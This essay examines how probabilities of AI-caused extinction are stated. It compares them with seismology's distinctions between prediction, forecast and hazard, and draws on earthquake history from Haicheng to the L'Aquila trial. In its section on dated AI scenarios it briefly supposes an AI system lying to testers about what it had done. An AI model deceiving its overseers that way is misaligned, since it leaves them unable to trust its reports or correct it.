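# Replacing point predictions of AI catastrophe with probabilistic hazard assessment

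## Predictions, forecasts and hazard, in seismology and in talk of AI catastrophe

When nobody can predict the date of the next harmful event, probabilistic hazard assessment gives the probability that events of various sizes will happen in a stated place and period. Seismologists use it to describe earthquakes. People who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe mostly describe the danger with a single percentage. On 8 September 2026, for example, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he and his colleagues sincerely think AI might kill every human being. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

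Hubinger was answering Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned that day. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports the exchange. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, then wrote that "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" could happen in the next few years. Hubinger called Coxon correct, although the end of the decade was three or four years away and Hubinger's own ten-year period runs to 2036. The three men agreed with each other that evening, but they had named three different periods and two different events.

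Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and many people took Hubinger's reply for either a gaffe or fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation. Other critics criticized the number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called it "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that listeners assume a probability is based on expertise and evidence, and that neither exists for extinction by AI.

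Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped invent neural networks, partly agreed with Hubinger. Semafor reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) that he told the BBC 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) responds to the second remark by asking what a sensible estimate would look like. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague expert forecasts is to tie them to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford points out that waiting is a poor way to test a forecast that everyone will die.

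Seismologists face a milder form of the same difficulty. They cannot say when the next large earthquake will strike a given town, and people there have to build without knowing. Seismologists therefore publish probabilities, and engineers use them to design buildings. Could AI catastrophe be estimated in the same way, and which parts of the seismologists' method would have no basis when applied to AI? Much of the dispute over Hubinger's post came from terms that seismologists have already had to define, so this section begins with those terms.

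### The seismologists' definitions

On 6 April 2009 an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila in central Italy, and a group of expert advisers later stood trial over the disaster. Within weeks of the earthquake, the Italian civil protection department appointed an International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting. The commission's report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), strictly distinguishes "prediction" from "forecast", which ordinary speech treats as synonyms.

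A prediction, in the commissioners' usage, is a flat statement that an earthquake in a certain size range will, or will not, occur in a certain area and time window. Predicting that one will occur is an alarm, which is false if nothing happens, and predicting that none will occur is an anti-alarm. A forecast gives the same kind of event a probability greater than zero and less than one. In both cases the forecaster has to fix the area, window and sizes first, because a loose enough choice makes any statement come true. The commissioners give the example of predicting an earthquake above magnitude 4 somewhere in Italy within the next year, which is almost sure to be right but adds nothing to what the Italian earthquake record already shows.

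Time-independent forecasts use only long-term average rates, on the assumption that earthquakes occur randomly in time, so an earthquake last week doesn't change the probabilities. In time-dependent forecasts, the probabilities depend on the information available when the forecast is made. Jordan and colleagues imagine a small area with a 0.01% chance of a large earthquake in some short window. After a few small earthquakes that might be foreshocks, the probability rises to 1%. The ratio of the two probabilities, here 100, is the probability gain. Even after this huge gain, there is a 99% chance that no large earthquake will occur in the window. An official could turn such a forecast into a prediction by sounding an alarm whenever the probability passed some threshold, but the commissioners warn that the alarm would always contain less information than the forecast.

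Seismology also distinguishes hazard from risk. Seismic hazard is a forecast of how intense the shaking and its side effects will be at one site over some future interval. Seismic risk is a forecast of the damage to society, usually in lives and money. Risk depends on the hazard, on exposure (who and what is there), and on vulnerability (how easily they are harmed).

Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research written for forecasters, uses the example of a village in an earthquake zone. The hazard, in the commission's sense, is the chance that shaking above some strength reaches the village in, say, the next fifty years. The villagers and their houses are the exposure. The houses are badly built and there is no warning system, and that is the vulnerability. If half the villagers move away, exposure falls; if the rest reinforce their walls, vulnerability falls. Both steps reduce the risk,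 and neither does anything to the hazard. (Cooke himself, like many people who study disasters, uses "hazard" for the earthquake itself.)

Two days after Hubinger's post, Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, tried to fill in the same terms for AI. Exposure was easier than the others, being at most every human life from some point in the next decade onwards. If AI helps somebody design a virus that kills everyone, the virus is the direct cause of death, and how far it would spread is a question for epidemiologists, not for people who test language models. Benthall is right that much of the needed evidence lies outside AI research, but AI still belongs in the assessment because a tool that makes such viruses easier to design raises the hazard.

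The chance that AI kills all humans is the chance that some dangerous event begins, multiplied by the chance that nobody survives it. It is therefore more like the chance that an earthquake kills everyone in a village than the chance of strong shaking. One person could reach 10% by thinking a disastrous loss of control 50% likely and extinction 20% likely if it happens. Another could reach the same figure by putting those chances at 12.5% and 80%. The first would spend the next billion dollars on helping people survive a disaster, and the second would spend it on preventing one.

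### Dated claims, yes-or-no claims and bare probabilities

Reports on AI use "prediction" for at least three kinds of statement, only some of which the commissioners would call predictions.

Some claims about AI catastrophe give a time frame but no probability. According to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), published by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, Hinton said on the BBC programme *Newsnight* in September 2026 that he used to think the disaster might be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be ten or less. Coxon's "could kill us all by the end of the decade" also leaves the likelihood open, because "could" is compatible with any probability above zero. With "will" in place of "could", the sentence would be a prediction in the full sense, and it would have failed if anyone were still alive when the next decade began.

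A yes-or-no claim states whether something will happen. An example is the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is an AI far more capable than people. The title gives a condition and an outcome but no date, so no event can count against the claim until someone builds such a system. The mathematician Timothy Gowers read the book while trying to make up his mind on the subject, as he describes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026).

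P(doom) is one person's bare probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that Hinton's predictions are all wrong and that his number rests on neither science nor research. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen (凤凰网, *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, 2026). By the commission's definitions, Hinton is right that his figure of 10 to 20% is not a prediction, and no single outcome could show it to be flatly wrong. But it is a forecast, whatever he meant by it, so it is open to the same questions as any other forecast.

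Hubinger's figure does better under such questions than most. The death of all humans is a clearly defined event, and he gave a period, but he did not give a specific probability, because ">10%" covers both 11% and 60%. In Shendruk's list, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is at 10–25%, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety is above 80% and Yudkowsky is above 95%, all without a period. The event also varies. Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that "doom" can mean literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

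Hubinger did not say whether his figure assumes that companies keep racing or that governments step in. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, did make his forecast conditional. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Hubinger also did not publish a model, meaning a set of steps with a probability for each from which a reader could calculate the total, or commit to revising the figure at any particular time. People usually hear a new p(doom) because an interviewer has asked for one.

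When a probability is published without its terms, people who repeat it soon add their own. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later changes it to "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, adds "without proper safeguards", a condition missing from the sentence that gives the figure. The *Newsnight* report on 凤凰网 credits the estimate to Coxon. These changes all appeared within eight days, while the 10% figure stayed the same.

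The complaint that nobody measured anything is harder to judge. Gold is correct that these probabilities are personal degrees of belief, built mostly from judgment. But seismologists use judgment too. Jordan and colleagues note that when seismologists have too little data to choose between rival models, they weight the models by expert opinion. They record the weights in a branching diagram called a logic tree, where colleagues can find and dispute them. Seismologists also have measurements of past earthquakes to build their models and later ones to test them, while there is no similar record of extinctions caused by AI. Some critics conclude that such probabilities are too unreliable for policy, which is a claim about whether they can be tested. Expert panels and automated forecasters have begun to specify events and deadlines. Their work doesn't show how to interpret the figures already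 in circulation, but some arithmetic helps with those.

### From a ten-year probability to a yearly rate

Suppose that an event has the same small chance of happening in every short stretch of time, provided it has not happened yet. Call that chance per year λ (lambda), the hazard rate. Cut a period of T years into n short steps. The chance of getting through one step is 1 − λT/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number multiplied by itself n times, which approaches exp(−λT) as the steps shrink. The probability of at least one event in the period is whatever remains:

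P = 1 − exp(−λT)

For a 10% chance in ten years, exp(−10λ) must equal 0.90, so λ = −ln(0.90)/10 = 0.0105, or about 1.05% a year. This is slightly higher than the 1% that simple division gives, because humanity faces the later years' risk only if it survives the earlier ones, and the gap widens as the probability rises. Gowers mentions a 30% chance of extinction within five years as a view that is not extreme in some circles. That is 7.1% a year, nearly seven times the rate at the bottom of Hubinger's range.

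The period a probability covers matters as much as the percentage. Italy's national earthquake map shows, for each place, the strength of shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. The formula converts this to 0.21% a year, or once in about 475 years on average. Hubinger's 10% covers a shorter period, so its annual rate is five times the map's.

All of this assumes a constant rate, as time-independent earthquake forecasts do. A constant rate is hardly plausible for AI, and Hubinger does not seem to assume one. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that he called the danger from existing models "low" and worried about later systems able to improve themselves. When the rate varies, the sum of the yearly rates over the period replaces λT in the formula. For a 10% probability, that sum must be 0.105, but the 10% figure does not determine how it is spread over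 the period. The rate could be 1.05% in each of ten years, or zero for five years and then 2.1% a year for the next five.

The chance of extinction in the first five years is 5.1% under the flat version and zero under the late one. If humanity is still here in autumn 2031, someone who held the flat version would put the chance of extinction in the remaining five years at 5.1%, while someone who held the late version would still put it at the full 10%. A safeguard that became ready then would have missed about half of the danger under the flat version and none of it under the late one. Anyone deciding how fast to build the safeguard would want to know which version Hubinger had in mind.

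A p(doom) of 20% with no time limit only makes sense if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, perhaps because people learn to control the systems or stop building them. If the rate stayed constant, however small, P in the formula would approach 1 as T grew. People who give such figures rarely mention this assumption, which is optimistic about the long run even though most listeners find the figures gloomy.

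### Hubinger, Amodei and Hinton side by side

Hinton has given figures often enough that they can be compared with one another. Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat* reports his 2024 interview with BBC Radio 4, TechSpot reports a 2025 interview with the American network CBS, and Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports a conference session.

| Speaker and occasion | Event | Period | Figure | Reported by |
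|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, X, September 2026 | death of all humans | ten years | over 10% | VandeHei and Allen |
| Amodei, to Axios, 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | none | 25% | Axios |
| Hinton, BBC Radio 4, 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | 30 years | 10–20% | Madhyamam |
| Hinton, CBS, 2025 | AI takes control from humans | "eventually" | 10–20% | TechSpot |
| Hinton, conference session | catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | 20% | Digital Watch |
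| Hinton, *The Guardian*, October 2026 | human extinction | coming decades | 10–20% | 凤凰网 |

Amodei's 25% may not be gloomier than Hubinger's 10%, because it covers every way things could go really badly, including extinction. His probability of extinction must be below 25% unless he thinks extinction is the only such outcome. If extinction accounted for two-fifths of his 25%, he would also put it at 10%, over an unknown period. The choice of event can change an estimate considerably, even within one conversation. In a 2023 interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Christiano put the chance of "doom" shortly after human-level AI at up to 50-50, and the chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead at 10 to 20%.

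When two estimates are for the same event, the formula can at least convert them to the same time period. At a constant rate, Hinton's Radio 4 figure of 10–20% in 30 years means between 3.5% and 7.2% in ten, which is below Hubinger's estimate. But neither man believes the rate is constant, so the conversion shows roughly how far apart their statements are and can't be used to tell who is more worried about 2030.

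Hinton's own record is the hardest to interpret. His percentage has barely changed since 2024, but the period it covers has shortened. Ten per cent over 30 years is 0.35% a year. Ten per cent over ten years, which he called not unreasonable on *Newsnight*, is three times that annual rate. Either his estimate of the yearly danger has tripled in under two years, or he has kept a round number while the period changed. The second explanation is more likely, because in August 2026 he told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports.

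## Why seismologists stopped trying to predict individual earthquakes

In the early 1970s, many seismologists expected that they would soon be able to predict the time, place and size of an earthquake, and prediction was a main goal of the American earthquake programme that began in 1977. They had some reason for optimism, because Chinese seismologists appeared to have predicted one already.

### Haicheng and Tangshan

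*Memories of the Future*, an Oregon State University textbook chapter on earthquake forecasting, describes a Chinese forecast from 1975. That January, after a swarm of small earthquakes in north-east China, a national meeting forecast a magnitude 6 earthquake somewhere in a broad region of southern Manchuria. Early on 4 February, instruments near the city of Haicheng recorded more than 500 small shocks. The provincial government issued an alert, and people moved outdoors with their animals. At 7:36 that evening a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck, and in parts of the city more than 90% of the houses collapsed. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) estimated that such an earthquake might ordinarily have caused 100,000 casualties.

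Early reports claimed that very few people died in the 1975 Haicheng earthquake. In *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (1997), Geller, Jackson and colleagues cite an official Chinese publication from 1988 that gives 1,328 deaths and 16,980 injuries. They also suspect political pressure, since belief in prediction was a mark of party loyalty during the Cultural Revolution. Even the higher toll is small for a city in ruins, but it is unclear whether the prediction or the foreshocks saved people. In May 1995, a series of small shocks sent people in Kozáni and Grevena, in north-western Greece, running out of their houses. No official had warned them, but they were still outside when a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck, and nobody was killed.

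On 28 July 1976 an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 hit the city of Tangshan, 220 miles from Haicheng. It had no foreshocks, and there was no general warning. It killed about 250,000 people, by the official estimate. Chinese seismologists predicted another large earthquake the following month, at Songpan, which had foreshocks, as Haicheng had. They also raised many false alarms, which they did not publicize, and failed to predict the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake, which killed more than 80,000 people.

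### Parkfield and Tokai

American seismologists tried a more modest version at Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average once every 22 years. In 1984 the USGS estimated a 95% chance that the next one would come before January 1993. This was a forecast by the commission's definitions, though nearly everyone calls it the Parkfield prediction. Geophysicists installed instruments around the fault to detect any warning signs. The earthquake did not come until 28 September 2004.

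A 95% forecast should fail one time in twenty, so the miss alone doesn't prove that the USGS was wrong. The length of the delay is stronger evidence that it was. The forecasters had assumed that the gaps between earthquakes typically varied by a fifth of the 22-year average, or 4.4 years. The actual gap was 38 years, which exceeded the average by 16 years, more than three and a half times the assumed variation.

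The time-predictable model, which is more physical, did no better. It assumes that the next earthquake comes once the fault has rebuilt the strain released by the last one. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report that the fault at Parkfield had passed that point long before 2004. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, complained that the 1985 prediction was so vague that a chance earthquake could quite easily have matched it. Later versions of the model have more adjustable parameters, which makes them harder to prove wrong.

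Japan relied far more on prediction. The Tokai region, on the Pacific coast south-west of Tokyo, had its last great earthquake in 1854, and historical studies put the average interval at 117 years, which made the next one due around 1971. In 1978 the government passed a Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Law on the assumption that instruments would detect the earthquake before it struck. The prime minister could then declare an emergency, stopping trains and closing schools. In January 1995 an earthquake devastated Kobe, far from Tokai. Scientists had listed the fault responsible as one to watch, but officials had done nothing about it. In a government poll that September, 35% of respondents still thought that the Tokai earthquake could be predicted.

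A 1997 review concluded that the prediction experiment was not working, but the government continued it on a smaller budget. The government did not accept until 2017, when the Tokai earthquake had still not happened, that it could not count on a prediction. It kept the law but replaced the Tokai warnings with advisories about raised earthquake probabilities along the whole Nankai Trough, the undersea plate boundary that includes Tokai.

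### The search for a diagnostic precursor

Seismologists placed instruments at Parkfield and Tokai to find a diagnostic precursor, an observable change that reliably indicates where and when an earthquake will strike and how large it will be. Such a signal would have to appear before almost every large earthquake, or forecasters would miss many of them, and almost never at other times, or they would issue too many false alarms.

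An international association of seismologists began collecting proposed earthquake precursors in the late 1980s. By 1994 its reviewers had considered 40 nominations, rejected 31 and placed five on a preliminary list. Jordan and colleagues reviewed the evidence again after the earthquake in L'Aquila, where a technician's radon-based predictions had alarmed the public. They had good reason to take radon seriously, because cracking rock releases the gas in laboratory experiments and a published survey lists radon changes linked to 86 earthquakes. But only about a tenth of the recorded radon anomalies came before an earthquake, and instruments far from an earthquake often detected changes that nearer ones missed.

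The other candidates did no better. Two laser strainmeters about 20 km from the L'Aquila epicentre recorded no precursor, and they were sensitive enough to show that any slip beforehand had less than 0.00005% of the earthquake's seismic moment, a measure of its size. The most convincing magnetic signals preceded the Californian earthquake of 1989 and the Guam earthquake of 1993, but later analysts attributed them to solar activity or a faulty sensor. Animals react to small foreshocks, but the commissioners found no credible evidence that animals sense anything instruments cannot. Computer programs that search for patterns in past seismicity beat long-term average rates, but with probability gains of only two to four.

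The commissioners concluded that the search "has not yet produced a successful short-term prediction scheme". Parkfield had given the fairest test, since the instruments were already running when the 2004 earthquake came. Harris and Arrowsmith report that the instruments recorded nothing statistically unusual beforehand. Unlike the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes, it had no magnitude 5 foreshock. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005) concluded in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable.

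### Are earthquakes unpredictable in principle?

Geller and colleagues thought that decades of failed predictions had a physical explanation. Every earthquake starts as a small rupture, and whether the rupture stops or spreads depends on countless details of stress and strength throughout a large volume of rock, most of it out of reach of any instrument. Their evidence was that earthquakes follow the same statistical law from the tiniest to nearly the largest, with about a tenth as many events at each step up in magnitude. Those statistics give no sign that large earthquakes are a separate kind of event with its own preparation. The Parkfield data later fitted this view, because the rupture there probably began in a patch less than 30 metres across. If large and small earthquakes start alike, seismologists could not tell how large an earthquake would become even if they detected its start.

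Max Wyss, who had chaired the review of proposed precursors, disagreed in *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?* (1997). He pointed out that 10 to 30% of large earthquakes have foreshocks, which he took as a sign of a preparatory process that better measurements might reveal. He also argued that a large earthquake can't happen anywhere, because strain must build up first. Before a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in Hawaii in 1975, the ground had accumulated strain for decades, and the earthquake released the same amount. In the same exchange, Aceves and Park objected that researchers can test a proposed precursor only when an earthquake happens, so a few decades of failure prove little.

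Geller and his co-authors replied by comparing earthquakes to car accidents. Speeding often comes before a crash, but few speeding drivers crash, and even once a crash has begun nobody can tell how bad it will be. Foreshocks are a similarly poor basis for prediction, because seismologists can tell them from ordinary small earthquakes only after the larger earthquake has happened. Wyss was right that strain matters, but mainly as evidence of where large earthquakes can happen and roughly how often. Seismologists can use that evidence to make long-term forecasts, but not to predict the date of an earthquake.

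The dispute has since become one about degree. Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, compare earthquakes with a completely random process that has the same average rate. Let λ be the rate of earthquakes at a given moment, in light of everything that has happened before, and m the long-term average rate. The predictability per unit of time is then

G = E[λ ln(λ/m)]

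where E means the average over time. If past earthquakes carry no information about future ones, λ always equals m, the logarithm is zero and so is G. For real earthquakes G is above zero, mainly because earthquakes cluster. So earthquakes are partly predictable in the way that a biased coin is: a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time is more predictable than a fair one, though nobody can be sure of the next toss.

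Some researchers still hope to predict individual earthquakes. *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?* (Bletery and Nocquet, 2024) combined recordings from 3,026 GPS stations before 90 large earthquakes and found a faint movement in the last two hours, consistent with the faults starting to slip. Critics showed that the movement disappears after removing the noise that neighbouring stations share. Bletery and Nocquet confirmed this, but they also showed that the same filter can erase an artificial slip signal added to the data, and they estimated the chance that noise explains their result at well below 1%. However, the signal is much weaker without the three most heavily weighted earthquakes. Even if it is real, it is too faint to detect before any single earthquake, so nobody could use it for a warning today.

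Machine learning has not solved the problem either. GFZ's *Hidden seismicity patterns before large earthquakes uncovered* describes a 2026 study by the German geoscience centre, in which an algorithm grouped small earthquakes without being told what to look for. It found a distinctive pattern weeks to months before three large earthquakes, in L'Aquila, Chile and Turkey, all chosen because researchers already knew of precursors there. It found no such pattern before the 2016 Amatrice earthquake, in the same Italian mountains as L'Aquila, or the 2024 Noto earthquake in Japan. The lead researcher, Sadegh Karimpouli, said that this does not make deterministic prediction possible. In an earlier 30-week trial in China, an AI system missed one earthquake and predicted eight that never happened, Smithsonian Magazine reports. One of its developers called the problem "solvable in principle", but the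 director of his bureau called it intractable in UT Austin's *AI-Driven Earthquake Forecasting Shows Promise in Trials* (2023).

Most of the new work aims at better probabilities instead, and the standard to beat is the ETAS model, in which every earthquake temporarily raises the rate of further ones. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhu, 2026) reports that neural versions of this kind of model have yet to surpass a well-calibrated ETAS on a shared benchmark. Zhu's own system, which generates maps of possible future earthquakes much as image generators produce pictures, matches ETAS on daily forecasts and beats the simpler model that the USGS uses for aftershocks. Some apparent gains also come from comparison with a weak model. In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026), a neural network's lead over a simple linear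 model disappeared once the linear model had a separate baseline for each map square.

### What an alarm leaves out

Jordan and colleagues had another argument against prediction, which needs no physics. Suppose that seismologists publish a forecast for each of a thousand towns every week for a hundred weeks, or 100,000 forecasts in all. In 1,000 of them, recent tremors have raised the chance of a large earthquake to 1%. In the other 99,000 it is 0.01%. If the forecasts are accurate, about ten earthquakes will follow the higher forecasts and about ten the lower ones. An official who wants to turn the forecasts into yes-or-no alarms has to choose a threshold:

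| Sound the alarm when the chance is | Alarms | False alarms | Earthquakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0.01% | 100,000 | about 99,980 | none |
| at least 1% | 1,000 | about 990 | about 10 of 20 |
| above 1% | none | none | all 20 |

Every forecast was accurate, but no threshold gives acceptable results because the probabilities are always low. If the probability rose to 90% before most large earthquakes and stayed near zero otherwise, a threshold of 50% would work very well. A diagnostic precursor would have given seismologists probabilities like these.

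Even when the probabilities are high, people who hear an alarm learn only that the probability has passed a threshold someone else chose. A family might sleep outdoors at 0.5%, while a hospital might move its patients only at 20%. Each can apply its own threshold if it has the forecast probability, but neither can recover that probability from an alarm.

### Dated AI scenarios

Geller's physical argument does not apply to AI, because it depends on how rock breaks and nobody has shown that an AI catastrophe would grow from a small event in the same way. People also build AI systems deliberately, using chips, money and staff that others can partly observe, so there might be warning signs that faults do not give.

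The argument about alarms also applies to AI, because it depends only on arithmetic. At a constant rate, Hubinger's estimate of 10% in ten years is about 0.09% a month, so an alarm for any particular month would be false more than 99.9% of the time. Someone like Yudkowsky, who puts the chance above 95%, could expect a yes-or-no claim to come true if the period were long enough. But that claim would leave out the difference between 95% and 99.9%, which matters to anyone deciding whether prevention is worth attempting.

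Readers can easily mistake a forecast for a prediction. *AI 2027*, the best-known dated scenario, was published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. It is a detailed story in which AI systems overtake the best human programmers in early 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills humanity in 2030. Many readers took the title as a prediction, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors regarded 2027 as the most likely single year. Their median dates, by which they gave the change a 50% chance of having happened, were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 at publication, and by November 2025 he had moved it to around 2030.

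As of December 2026, the year in the title of "AI 2027" has not begun. If it passes without superintelligence, the story will have been wrong, but that will count only slightly against the forecast, which put more than half of the probability on later years. Forecasters should also move their medians when the evidence changes. The danger, as Jackson and Kagan saw at Parkfield, is that no outcome can refute a model that has enough room for adjustment. Kokotajlo's dates are at least on record, so readers can check how far he has moved them. But they are dates for what AI can do, and catastrophe follows in only one of the story's endings. Even a perfect forecast of when superintelligence will arrive would not give the probability that it kills anyone.

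No one could yet identify a diagnostic precursor of an AI catastrophe either. If testers caught an AI system lying to them about what it had done, the lie might be the equivalent of a foreshock, or of one of the many small tremors that lead to nothing. To calculate the probability gain, they would need to know how often such lies had come before a catastrophe and how often they had not. Seismologists had thousands of earthquakes to study and still found no diagnostic precursor. No AI catastrophe is on record, so testers can count only the cases in which nothing followed.

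## What the L'Aquila trial was about

In October 2012 an Italian judge convicted six scientists and one government official of manslaughter over the advice they gave before the L'Aquila earthquake. The prosecutors had accused them of assessing the danger carelessly and so reassuring people who had good reason to be afraid. Much of the world's press reported instead that the judge had punished them for failing to predict the earthquake, which nobody could have done.

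### The week before the earthquake

*Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) reconstructs the events from more than 1,100 pages of trial documents. Small tremors began around L'Aquila in the autumn of 2008 and grew more frequent from January 2009, with over 100 in March. Walls cracked, and schools often closed as a precaution.

Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at the physics laboratories under the nearby Gran Sasso mountain, measured radon as a hobby and believed he could use it to predict earthquakes. Jordan and colleagues count at least two of his predictions that winter as false alarms. *Communicating earthquake risk to the public* (Alexander, 2014) reports that Giuliani warned the authorities on 29 March that a strong earthquake was possible within a week, probably near the town of Sulmona. The warning leaked and caused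 alarm. The earthquake struck L'Aquila eight days later, so anyone who had fled there from Sulmona would have moved closer to it.

On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection office announced that it foresaw no more shocks. That afternoon a magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck, the strongest so far. Guido Bertolaso, head of the national civil protection department, telephoned the regional councillor responsible, Daniela Stati, and told her that her staff must never write such a thing. He said he was sending the Major Risks Commission, the government's panel of expert advisers, to L'Aquila the next day as "more of a media move". He then made a bolder claim than the one he had objected to, telling her the experts would say that a hundred magnitude 4 tremors were better than silence because they released energy, and so "there will never be the big one".

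A few minutes before the meeting was due to start at 6.30 pm on 31 March, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, gave an interview to a local television station outside the building. According to the transcript in the trial judgment (Tribunale di L'Aquila, 2012), he said that there was no danger, and that the scientific community kept telling him the situation was favourable because energy was being discharged continuously. He also said that the scientists had yet to evaluate the tremors. When the interviewer suggested a glass of wine in the meantime, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano. The station broadcast the interview after the meeting, so viewers could easily take it for the experts' conclusion.

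The meeting lasted an hour, and nobody recorded it. The participants signed the official minutes only on 6 April, after the earthquake, but a geologist from the department, Lorella Salvatori, had typed up her own notes on 1 April. Enzo Boschi, the head of the national geophysics institute, said a strong shock like the one that destroyed the city in 1703 was improbable in the short term, but that he could not absolutely exclude it. Franco Barberi, the volcanologist in the chair, saw no reason to treat a series of small tremors as the precursor of a large earthquake. According to Salvatori's notes, he added that swarms (clusters of tremors without one dominant shock) tend to stay at the same magnitude.

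Christian Del Pinto, a seismologist from the neighbouring region of Molise, was listening and disagreed. He telephoned his superior afterwards to point out that a week earlier the same argument would have set the maximum at magnitude 2.8, and then a magnitude 4 earthquake had struck. He asked how anyone would know if a magnitude 5 was coming the next week. Stati ended the meeting by thanking the experts for statements that would allow her to reassure the public.

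Late on 5 April two more shocks, the larger of magnitude 3.9, sent some people outdoors. Alexander investigated the case of a family of three who left their flat. The daughter slept in the car and survived. Her parents went back to bed on the advice of civil protection workers, and both died when the magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3.32 in the morning and the building collapsed.

### Do small tremors discharge a fault?

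Small tremors give almost no protection against a large earthquake. The idea De Bernardinis repeated, that they do, is plausible because strain builds up on a fault and every tremor releases some of it, but the amounts released are comparatively small. Each step of one magnitude multiplies the energy released by about 32, so the earthquake of 6 April released roughly 2,000 times as much energy as the one on 30 March. Bertolaso's hundred magnitude 4 tremors would have released less than 4% of the energy released on 6 April.

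Faults don't produce enough small earthquakes to release as much energy as a large one. For every magnitude 6 earthquake there are about ten of magnitude 5, which together release only about a third as much energy. A hundred magnitude 4 earthquakes release about a tenth as much as the magnitude 6.

Each earthquake also shifts stress onto the rock around it, which can set off others, and occasionally a larger one. A swarm therefore tends to raise the probability of a large earthquake for a while. *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good* (Cartlidge, 2015) reports that most scientists reject the discharge idea but disagree about what a swarm implies. Boschi testified that a swarm makes a large earthquake neither more nor less likely. The Bologna seismologist Francesco Mulargia disagreed. In an interview for *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge,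 2015), he said that ninety-nine swarms in a hundred lead to nothing major, but that a swarm is still "an important warning sign". Mulargia's view fits the way earthquakes cluster much better than Boschi's does.

The defendants gave the court incompatible explanations of why nobody at the meeting had corrected the idea. Giulio Selvaggi, who directed the national earthquake centre, was sure it had not come up, and said he would have jumped out of his chair if he had heard it. Claudio Eva, a geophysicist from Genoa, remembered Barberi raising it. Eva thought it was nonsense, but Barberi had attributed it to the head of the department, so Eva chose a euphemism "to say and not say". Barberi said he had mentioned it a little ironically. Bertolaso, questioned as a witness, said he was only then learning that the theory was wrong. He said he had repeated it many times and none of the scientists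 had objected.

### From "not predictable" to "no danger"

The commission defines an anti-alarm as a prediction that no damaging earthquake will occur. The public statements of that week look very different when classified by the commission's definitions.

| When | Who | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | regional civil protection office | no more shocks are foreseen | anti-alarm |
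| 30 March | Bertolaso, by telephone | the big one will never come | anti-alarm |
| 31 March, before the meeting | De Bernardinis, on television | there is no danger | anti-alarm |
| 31 March, in the meeting | Boschi | a shock like that of 1703 is improbable soon, but possible | forecast without a number |
| 31 March, after the meeting | Barberi, on television | swarms very rarely lead to anything worse, but a stronger shock is possible | forecast without a number |
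| 1 April | Studio Aperto, national television news | there is no danger | anti-alarm |

Barberi explained in his interview that the anti-alarms were unjustified because scientists could rule out a stronger shock only if they could predict earthquakes, which they could not. Neither De Bernardinis nor Giuliani had the knowledge of the future that their claims required.

The officials went wrong by treating a refutation of Giuliani as evidence about whether an earthquake was coming. The claim that nobody can predict an earthquake became a claim that there was no reason to expect one, and then that there would not be one. The scientists were right that Giuliani had no way of knowing that one was coming. But a worthless prediction doesn't change the probability of an earthquake, which the tremors at L'Aquila had already raised above its usual level.

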